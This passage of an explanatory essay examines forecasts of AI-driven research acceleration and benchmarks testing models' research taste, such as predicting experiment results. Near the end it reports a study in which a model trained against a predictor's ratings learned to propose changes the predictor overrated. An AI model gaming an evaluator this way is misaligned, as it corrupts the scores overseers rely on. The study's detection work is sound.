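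Greenblatt's reply settles what the milestones mean, but it supports the multiplier of 25 better than the multiplier of 5, because the superhuman coder has to match people only at engineering. Research could still wait for people to choose and interpret experiments. Compute would also still be scarce. One commenter on Newman's post compared AI research with pure mathematics. A billion fast copies of each of the best thousand mathematicians could plausibly make mathematics progress more than 1,000 times as fast, because mathematicians hardly need experiments. AI researchers do need them, so the larger multipliers depend on how much more an AI with excellent taste could learn from each unit of compute.

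### The AI Futures Model, term by term

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the list of guessed speed-ups with equations in which taste has its own term:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is roughly how many experiments a lab runs, and taste is how much it gets from each one on average. A lab that runs the same number of experiments but chooses ones worth twice as much doubles its research effort.

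Throughput depends on experiment compute and coding labour, which are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the lab has plenty of the other. Economists often write such a relationship like this:

throughput = (*αE*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *E* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour, both measured relative to a starting value of 1, and *α* is the weight on compute. When *ρ* is negative, the two are complements, and the closer *ρ* is to zero, the weaker complements they are. Suppose *α* is one half and AI multiplies coding labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. Throughput only doubles if *ρ* is −1, but rises about sixfold if *ρ* is −0.2. These values are illustrative, but they show why a modest disagreement about *ρ* leads to very different forecasts for a lab with abundant code. In either case, each further increase in coding labour helps less, so the AI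 Futures Project expects gains from coding automation to matter less as compute runs short.

The next equation turns research effort into better software:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*) × research effort

*S* is software efficiency, or how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, and *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If *b* were zero, a constant research effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. The group's median calculation sets *b* at 0.315, which means research effort has to grow by about 24% each time software efficiency doubles to keep software improving at the same percentage rate.

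An AI's taste improves with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better software therefore gives the lab an AI with better taste, which increases research effort and leads to still better software.

### What an AI adds to a lab's taste

The model uses a distribution of human taste to work out how much AI taste helps a lab. The distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The median researcher scores 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a lab of a thousand, scores 3.7. The standard deviation of the logarithm, *σ*, is therefore about 0.42.

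Now give everyone an AI whose taste is at level *K*. Researchers with taste below *K* follow the AI's suggestions, which raises them to *K*, while the others rely on their own judgement. The lab's taste is the average of whichever is higher for each person:

average taste = *K* × Φ(ln *K*/*σ*) + e^(*σ*²/2) × Φ(*σ* − ln *K*/*σ*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean. The first part of the formula covers researchers whom the AI raises to its level, and the second covers those already better than the AI.

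| AI's taste (*K*) | Its rank among researchers | Lab's average taste | Compared with no AI | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.09 | – | – |
| 0.75 | 25th percentile | 1.13 | 1.04 times | 1.51 times |
| 1 | Median | 1.23 | 1.12 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 | 95th percentile | 2.02 | 1.85 times | 1.01 times |
| 3.7 | 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.4 times | 1.00 times |

The rule fits the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher because the last row shows a whole lab with the taste of its best member.

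An AI with the taste of a median researcher raises the lab's average taste by only 12%, because half the staff are already better. An AI at the 25th percentile, the level that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected of a superhuman coder, adds 4%. Most of the gain comes as the AI improves from the median to the top of the human range. Kokotajlo notes that, with his settings, AI reaches median taste at about the time it makes coders ten times as fast. Coding would therefore speed up greatly before AI helped much with taste.

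The last column compares the lab with one that simply follows the AI. Human judgement makes the lab's choices about 50% more valuable when the AI is at the 25th percentile, but only 1% more valuable when the AI is at the 95th, even though one researcher in 20 still has better taste than the AI. Under this rule, people lose nearly all their influence on the speed of research well before AI matches the best of them, because the rule counts each person's choices equally.

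### Could taste alone make research accelerate?

Once AI has surpassed every human researcher, the lab's taste is the AI's taste. The AI Futures Project then considers what would happen if compute and coding stayed fixed and only better taste sped up research. If each doubling of research speed then takes less time than the one before, the group calls this a "taste-only singularity."

Let *m* be the number of times that taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as software, so taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. Putting this into the software equation gives:

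percentage growth rate of software ∝ *S*^(*m* − *b*)

Growth accelerates if *m* is greater than *b*, because better software then improves taste faster than it uses up the easy ideas. If *m* is smaller, progress slows down because improvements in taste don't fully offset the extra difficulty.

By the same algebra, each doubling of taste takes 2^(*b*/*m* − 1) times as long as the last. The group's median calculation uses 0.315 for *b* and 0.248 for *m*, which gives 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first took 10 weeks, the next three would take 12, 14 and 17. In the earlier forecast for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the four doublings would take 10, 7, 5 and 3 weeks.

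Under Lifland's settings, successive doublings got faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The latter share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, partly because Lifland assumed that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together. The same post also gives a 38% chance that the whole period from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as short as in the median forecast for *AI 2027*. This is a separate estimate that allows for growing compute, which can make progress fast even when taste alone couldn't sustain it.

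In the median case, taste alone does not accelerate progress, but small errors in the inputs could reverse this result. If *m* were about 27% higher, taste alone would be enough to sustain progress at a steady pace.

### How much the inputs can bear

The least reliable input may be the 3.7 that describes the spread of human taste. It draws on a survey in which 12 people guessed how much their colleagues' judgement is worth. Nobody measured the value of the experiments that good and mediocre researchers had chosen. The answers fit a lognormal curve fairly well, since taste rises at about the same rate from the median to the top as from the 90th percentile to the top. This helps to justify using a lognormal curve, but not the estimate of its width.

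The spread in taste among researchers strongly affects the taste-only calculation. If AI moves through the human range at a given pace, it gains more from each step when the best researchers are far better than the median, so *m* rises with the spread. The following figures change only the spread and keep the group's median values for the other inputs.

| Best researcher compared with the median | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
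|---|---|
| 3.25 times, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight people | 33% longer |
| 3.7 times, as in the AI Futures Model | 20% longer |
| 5.3 times | The same length |
| 10 times | 18% shorter |

The last row draws on an estimate by a commenter on Newman's post, who thought that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse than the best at using compute. That estimate covers more than taste, but it shows how far apart informed guesses can be. The difference between "about four times" and "ten times" may look small in a survey, but the two answers lead to opposite conclusions about whether research would accelerate.

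The pace at which AI moves through the human range of taste is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the human range on various other measures, so the estimate assumes that taste improves about as fast as AI did on those measures. As the previous section described, Greenblatt thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to work as agents. If *m* were half the group's median value, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the taste-only loop would quickly die out.

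Thomas Kwa of METR has questioned the way the model averages taste across a lab. The few researchers with the best taste often set direction for many others, so they have more influence than their share of the headcount. If a handful of leaders with taste of 3.7 make half of a lab's important choices and the rest of the staff make the other half, the lab's taste without AI is about 2.4, more than twice the 1.09 in the table. A median-level AI then improves it by 3%, and an AI as good as the best researcher multiplies it by only 1.5, compared with 3.4 under the averaging rule.

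Such a lab would get less from automating taste because it already makes good use of its best people. Those people would also matter for longer, because an AI at the 95th percentile would still choose much worse than they do. Giving it their half of the decisions would lower the lab's taste by nearly 30%. The averaging rule seems least realistic for strategic taste, since one person's choice of problem can occupy a whole team. It is easier to defend for tactical taste, where each researcher makes many small decisions alone. The correction doesn't change the taste-only condition, though, because by then AI makes every choice.

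The model has to extrapolate to AIs with better taste than the best human. The group defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, measured in standard deviations. If the lognormal curve continued that far, such an AI would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the taste of the median researcher. Kwa says he has no idea whether this is right. The model includes a ceiling on taste, so taste grows more slowly than the curve implies, but no survey of human researchers can show where the ceiling is.

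Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in April 2025 that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. They argued that returns don't seem to diminish sharply near the top of the human range, and that people are probably not close to the limits of intelligence. Even if both points are true, the size of the gain is uncertain, because it also depends on which ideas are available.

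Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work equally well, and enough compute to test 50. Choosing at random would find two or three good ones. A researcher with four times that success rate would find ten. A perfect judge would find all 50, which is 20 times better than chance and the most that taste could achieve. An AI could do more if it thought of better ideas, or if a few ideas were worth hundreds of times as much as the rest. How far an AI could surpass human taste therefore depends on how research ideas vary in value as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

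### If progress is mostly perspiration

If AI advances mainly through incremental work, as Anthropic believes (see the previous section), taste would limit the speed of research less. A lab would often know which experiment to run next without much inspiration, and more workers would help it finish its planned experiments faster.

In the example of 1,000 ideas, a lab that could test every idea would find all 50 good ones whatever its taste. Taste is valuable because the lab can test only some of its ideas. The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by throughput, so a lab with ten times the throughput gets just as large a percentage gain from better taste as before. In the example, that gain disappears once the lab can test everything. Anthropic's argument therefore fits parts of the work where each experiment takes little compute, such as tuning the training of a small model. Karpathy's agent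 found improvements in that kind of tuning that he had missed.

But perspiration uses compute. Agents that test ideas without choosing them carefully need more experiments for each success, and a lab can't run many experiments at the scale of its main models. If the number of experiments is fixed, the lab can get more from them only by choosing or designing them better. Incremental work also involves choices, such as which failure to investigate and whether a small gain will survive at larger scale. These choices require tactical taste, which the estimate of 3.7 is also meant to cover.

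Greenblatt's trials, described in the previous section, offer some evidence against relying on effort alone. His agents tried many small adjustments on an AI research problem that was already well optimised, and gained little from them. Easy improvements may run out, after which even experiments that use few resources need better ideas.

### The whole loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and AI researchers, ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when better AI would keep speeding up its own progress without more people or compute. They ask how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one, rather than estimating each skill separately.

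Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and computing power devoted to it, so Cunningham and colleagues take the return to be about 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much research effort rises with each extra point. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.
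- **The effect of better algorithms on AI ability.** Past models suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The middle number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure has been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely too high. Using 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6, so the loop isn't yet strong enough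 to sustain acceleration by itself.

The 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness in research was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. But the threshold may be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If labs are increasing their research inputs faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in the growth of efficiency, the return to research is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge these uncertainties and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

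The taste-only condition in the AI Futures Model has the same form, with taste as the only way in which better AI increases research effort. Its median value of *m*/*b* is about 0.8, also below 1. The two results don't confirm each other, because one is an estimate of how much AI helps researchers today and the other is a projection for a lab that no longer needs them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a lack of taste as one reason the loop might weaken. If agents can do only some parts of research, each increase in their ability adds less, because people still have to do the rest. They also show how progress could surge and then stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI finds a way to run one of them with a hundredth of the compute. The total compute falls by only about half, and further improvements to the same process save almost nothing.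 This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms instead of working hours.

They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. If taste also matters most in the work that is hardest to check, labs could report large gains from automated research for a while and then find that progress still depends on the problems their agents handle badly. They don't establish this result, though their equations allow it, and they leave modelling taste to future work.

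They also suggest how labs could supply better numbers. A lab could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, though that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. An earlier attempt used past changes in the prices of labour and experiment compute to estimate how well labour can replace compute, but it was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose well-designed interviews with lab staff to study AI's weaknesses in research, including taste.

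## Testing AI judgement against what happened when experiments were run

The figures for human taste in the forecasts above come from surveys in which people guess how good their colleagues' choices are. A more direct test is to have a model or a person read the plan for an experiment and predict the result, then compare the prediction with the actual result. In the sparse-attention example, the researcher could ask a model, before training anything, how much accuracy she will lose on long documents. Benchmarks such as *TASTE* instead score a model by how often it agrees with human experts.

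Predicting results is only part of taste. A lab with an accurate predictor could skip experiments that were going to fail or whose results it already knew. But the lab would still have to judge which results are worth having. A lab that always ran the experiment with the highest predicted score would never run a risky one that might settle an important question.

### Choosing the better of two published ideas

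*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. Each question describes a research goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its own rules, and two methods for reaching it. The model has to pick the method that won on more of the tests in the original paper. Wen and colleagues took the ideas from papers at major AI conferences and compared only methods from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings. The benchmark has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 hand-checked pairs for testing.

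Existing models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winner 51.9% of the time, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers, and the company's reasoning models o1 and o3 did little better. The scores are low partly because Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that tends to choose whichever idea comes first therefore loses marks, even if it knows something about the ideas.

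After fine-tuning on the 6,000 training pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. At least one idea in each test pair was published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the result. The same fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45% to 53.7%. If the training pairs had contained an obvious clue to the answer, the weaker model should have learned to use it too.

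Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers in natural-language processing, five for each of five topics. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, picked after the answers were known, would together have got 27 right. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error on the system's score is about 14 percentage points either way. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend before committing months to a project. The comparison is good evidence that experts find such predictions hard, but weaker evidence that the system beats experts who take their time.

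### Ideas that readers like and ideas that work

Researchers mostly publish methods that beat the alternatives in their own tables, so a model could do well on published pairs by spotting which method is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding a famous lab's name to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. Some of these involved a preference for complex or specialised ideas.

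Unpublished ideas give a cleaner test. Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, taken from a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. A language model agent had written about half of them and human experts the rest. Researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Removing ties left 33 ideas to compare with their baselines, and the system predicted the winner for 21 of them (63.6%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most new ideas lose to their baselines, always predicting that the baseline wins would also beat a coin.

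In the work by Si and colleagues, expert readers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of the human experts. That advantage disappeared in a linked study in which researchers carried out ideas from both sources. This may be because a short proposal can leave out the details on which an idea fails, or because some ideas seem new when experienced people have already thought of them and dropped them. Wen and colleagues similarly found that mathematically complex ideas often misled their own experts. A model trained or tested on readers' ratings could therefore get better at writing attractive proposals without getting better at research.

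### Predicting the size of a gain

Studies published in October 2026 asked models how much a change would help, as well as whether it would. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. They started from a middling solution to each and had three AI models propose and carry out 288 changes. Half of the prompts asked for improvements and half for plausible changes that would worsen the score, so that the results would include both gains and losses.

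Five models then read the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After dropping failed cases, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas left. They measured each score change in units of *σ*, the standard deviation of the actual score changes in the same competition.

| Model | *R*² | Right about better or worse | Share of the best idea's gain | Average actual change per 1*σ* predicted |
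|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.8*σ* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.7*σ* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.7*σ* |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.7*σ* |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.6*σ* |

*R*² measures how closely the predictions follow the results, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. The fourth column estimates how much a lab would gain over the average idea by running only the idea the model ranks highest, as a share of what it would gain by running the best idea. If the predictions and results follow bell curves, this share is √*R*². By this estimate, a lab that followed Opus 5.5 would get 70% of the possible gain.

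Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When the actual improvement was 2*σ*, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2*σ*. But any forecaster who is unsure and hedges sensibly will show this pattern. A lab using the predictions to choose experiments needs to know how much improvement follows when a model predicts 1*σ*. The last column gives this figure, calculated by dividing *R*² by the slope of Bansal and colleagues' fitted line. It is less than 1*σ* for every model, so the ideas a model rates most highly tend to produce smaller improvements than it predicts.

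Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and Astra's was only 0.02 on classifying leaves. Some large changes were easier to foresee than others. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one proposal added a column recording the giver's username, where known, which nearly gives away the answer. The score improved by 2.75*σ*, close to the 2.96*σ* Opus 5.5 had predicted. On dog breeds, Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger, expecting this to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29*σ*, but the score rose by 1.00*σ*. The dog-breed prediction was closer to a test of taste because it needed a feel for how training behaves, whereas the pizza prediction needed careful reading.

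Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how much of the variation that Opus 5.5 missed was chance. In a side test in *TasteVal*, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the benchmark's tasks, after seeing earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. To measure how much the results varied by chance, the developers repeated 24 experiments nine times each.

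Always repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and a perfect predictor would still have an error of about 0.21. The newest models have closed roughly half of that gap. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. They may already be closer to the limit than this suggests, because the 0.21 leaves out the variation from an agent implementing the same plan in slightly different ways.

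### Past experiments help more than longer thinking

Competitions on small datasets differ greatly from the work of an AI lab. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about language models themselves. They assembled 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which together took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments changed, for example, the architecture, the learning-rate schedule (how large a step the model takes at each stage of training) or how a finished model runs. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes whose results it had not seen.

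Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the truth. Averaged over five settings, Opus 5 scored 0.51 without records of past experiments and 0.77 when its prompt included records from the same setting. In one of these settings, they compared 13 models. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, and the strongest without them scored 0.62. For one model, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89.

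This supports Sourbut's account, in which researchers build up taste by observing experiments and longer thinking adds fairly little. It also means that a test without past records can understate how well a model would choose inside a lab, where it could read years of experiment logs. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model on past runs instead of putting them in the prompt. This model was better at predicting what machine-learning programs would do than two much larger models that relied only on a prompt, although it was weakest at predicting which programs would run out of time.

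Taste gained in one setting carried over to another, but less well. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 only records from other settings, its average score on five pretraining setups rose from 0.63 to 0.73, though on one of the five the records didn't help it choose better experiments. A cruder statistical method, which copied the results of similar experiments, predicted that a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), would help in Nanochat, a small training setup, because such variants had mostly helped in other setups. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant did harm. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records, so it evidently took Nanochat's existing optimiser into account.

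### Judging a run that has already started

Researchers also have to decide whether to let a training run continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with their settings and some of their code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 means the model did no better than assuming the last measurement would stay the same, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

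GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on loss curves, which usually fall smoothly as a model learns. A statistical program that extends the curve without knowing anything about the experiment scored 0.62, so most of that score can be achieved from the curve alone. Knowledge of the experiment helped more in reinforcement learning, where rewards jump around. Opus 5 scored 0.43 on those runs and the program scored 0.13. Every method lost most of its skill on runs uploaded by the public, which often had few measurements. No method could reliably warn that a run was about to fail, although Owen's interviewees had expected monitoring to be among the easier parts of research to automate.

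Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models to test changes that take effect only after the first 20% of training, so the visible part of the training curve holds no clue about them. One change stopped updating the part of the model that turns words into numbers. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point was right in 46% of the 36 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, given a description of the change, each picked the better run in all 36. But every pair tested the same change under different settings and random seeds, so the perfect score is close to one correct judgement repeated 36 times. On a second change, which altered the length of the final slowdown in training, Opus 5 was right in 73% of 33 pairs.

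The forecasts could save compute in pretraining. For ten groups of pretraining runs, Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping every run a fifth of the way through except the one GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. This would have come very close to the best result, with 34% to 43% less compute than would have been needed by keeping the runs that were ahead at that point. The forecasts brought no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

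### Anthropic's next-step test

All of these tests use experiments that end in a score. Anthropic's next-step test, described above, instead uses work sessions by the company's own researchers between January and March 2026, on questions such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did poorly on a benchmark. A copy of Claude judged whether a model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

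The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposals 64% of the time at the 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. At the 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' proposals about 20% of the time. The first set favours the models, because the researcher had gone wrong each time and almost any sensible proposal could beat that choice.

The second set has the opposite bias. The researcher's move had worked, and the model's alternative had to look better than a known success. Neither percentage describes an ordinary day's decisions, which include both kinds of moment and many in between. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a fraction *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. Then:

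model's overall win rate = 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

The model wins 24% of the time if one in ten of the researchers' decisions is a detour, and 42% if half are. It matches the researchers only if about two-thirds are detours. The 20% figure for strong moments covers several models, so Mythos Preview may do better, but it would have to do much better to change the conclusion.

The rise from Opus 4.5's 51% to Mythos Preview's 64% is about 17 more wins out of 129, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

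The judge is a harder problem because nobody ran the experiments the models proposed, so only the researcher's choice has a known result. The judge has to estimate how the model's proposal would have turned out, and because it is a Claude model, it may favour another Claude's reasoning. Anthropic used the second set to check for this. The judge did not favour the AI there, so it does not always favour AI.

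That check doesn't rule out that the judge relied on hindsight, because in both sets it had access to the outcome of the researcher's move. If it preferred the models' proposals whenever the researcher's move had failed, and the researcher's move whenever it had worked, the models would score high on the first set and low on the second, however good their proposals were. Every session in the first set also got back on track, so the judge had a rough indication of the right step. The test therefore leaves out problems that nobody solved, where good judgement might matter most.

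Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. On average, a model's prediction for its own idea was only 0.01*σ* more optimistic than other models' predictions for the same idea, after adjusting for how optimistic each model's predictions are in general. But those predictions were about a score that can be checked, whereas Anthropic's judge had to compare steps that nobody took. A stronger version of Anthropic's test would pick moments at random, before anyone knew the outcome, and carry out both the researcher's step and the model's. A lab could afford to do this many times for debugging and small experiments.

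### Where a good score can mislead

A model may predict results accurately because they were in its training data. The usual sign is lower accuracy on material that can't have been in that data. Wen and colleagues' system went from 77% on published pairs to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, although the second set is too small and too different to show that memory explains the drop. Zhao and colleagues give a clearer example with a statistical predictor trained on past runs. It scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same group as the test run, and 0.28 when they left that group's runs out. The ideas that Bansal and colleagues tested were new, but the Kaggle competitions they used are old and have public leaderboards, so a model's training data may already include which methods do well in each.

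Choosing between ideas supplied by somebody else is also easier than coming up with a good one. When Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's proposals did so, compared with 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 69% of all the ideas, so it was better at judging a mixed list of proposals than at producing improvements.

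A predictor can also become less accurate when another model is trained to get high ratings from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to training recipes and rewarded it according to another model's predictions. Early in training, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the proposing model had learned to suggest changes that the predictor overrated. One was an optimiser change for Nanochat that the predictor rated as helpful but that did harm. When Lin and colleagues regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results, its accuracy stayed at 61%. A high score on a fixed list of ideas therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor will be reliable once agents learn to generate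 ideas it rates highly.

The experiments are also very small by the standards of a leading lab. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, and the 72 models that Zhao and colleagues trained had 124 million. Results at this size may not hold for a much larger model, which is why labs retest promising ideas at increasing scale. None of these studies measures how often the AI's predictions hold at small scale but fail at the next one. Labs could do this fairly easily by recording the AI's prediction each time they promote an idea to a larger run.

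### Problems somebody else has chosen

In each of these tests, people had already chosen the problem. Wen and colleagues gave the research goal, Kaggle set the competitions, and Anthropic's researchers decided what to investigate before the session began. The tests cover choosing a method, estimating its effect, stopping a run and picking the next step, all of which require tactical taste.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing strategic taste. AI agents made several attempts at each of 100 research tasks. After seeing the first 20% of every attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one, compared with 0.54 for the best statistical method. A lab could use such a ranking to decide which tasks to give its next agents.

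But when the model had only the task descriptions, without the early progress, its error in forecasting final scores was four to five times as large. A researcher choosing between long texts and training data has to decide before anyone has made that progress. She also has to judge how much a solution would matter, which she can't infer from a task's remaining room for improvement.

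## Testing AI judgement against the choices of human researchers

Nobody knows in advance how much a research problem will matter, so some benchmarks use people's choices as the correct answers. They test whether a model prefers the same proposals as experts, or whether it proposes ideas that a research field later pursues. These tests can measure strategic taste, which tests based on results barely measure. But this approach works only if the people chose well, and experienced researchers disagree a great deal.

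### How *TASTE* works

Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* to measure how well a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Much safety research concerns future AI systems, so it is often too early to check whether a project would help.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The researchers added some questions and ended up with 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, based partly on how closely they resembled the human-written proposals, left three per question, or 135 in all.

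Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's idea). Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored the proposals alone, and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's revised scores with those of two others who hadn't influenced them.

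The benchmark uses pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. There were 166 such pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The right answer for each pair is the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

### How often researchers agree with each other

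Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Agreement was 53% at the start and 68% among strong-confidence judgements after discussion. The second figure leaves out about four-fifths of the judgements, and over all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Discussion may still have helped where researchers ended up sure of their view, because averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so its difference from the 59% before discussion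 could be chance.

Agreement of 53% sounds as if taste hardly exists, but it doesn't show that. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If agreement is 53%, *a* is about 62%. A single researcher's choice would then be weak evidence, but a majority vote of 11 such researchers would be right about 80% of the time. On this reading, taste is a skill that can be measured, but only with many judges.

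It may be wrong to assume that one proposal is really better. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 28% of them, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how well the proposals answered the question. In another 9%, a researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work. More discussion could resolve these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. For example, one researcher preferred a simple first experiment on whether jailbreaks, which trick a model into breaking its rules, leave traces. Her partner thought the proposal merely carried out what the question had asked for, and they agreed to disagree.

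If researchers disagree mainly in their predictions, they should agree more once they know the outcome. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of taste in long tasks, has some evidence for this. After reviewers learned the outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear judgements matched the benchmark's answer. But agreement is easy in hindsight, and knowing the outcome can't settle disputes about which outcomes are worth having.

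The proposals in *TASTE* were also unusually alike. One model wrote all of them, a filter removed the weakest, and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. Among strong-confidence judgements after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the two scores differed by at least two points, although the 83% comes from only 18 comparisons. So researchers' taste may be fairly reliable at separating good ideas from bad ones but poor at ranking ideas of similar quality. Lab researchers probably spend much of their time choosing between ideas of similar quality.

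### Model scores and two biases

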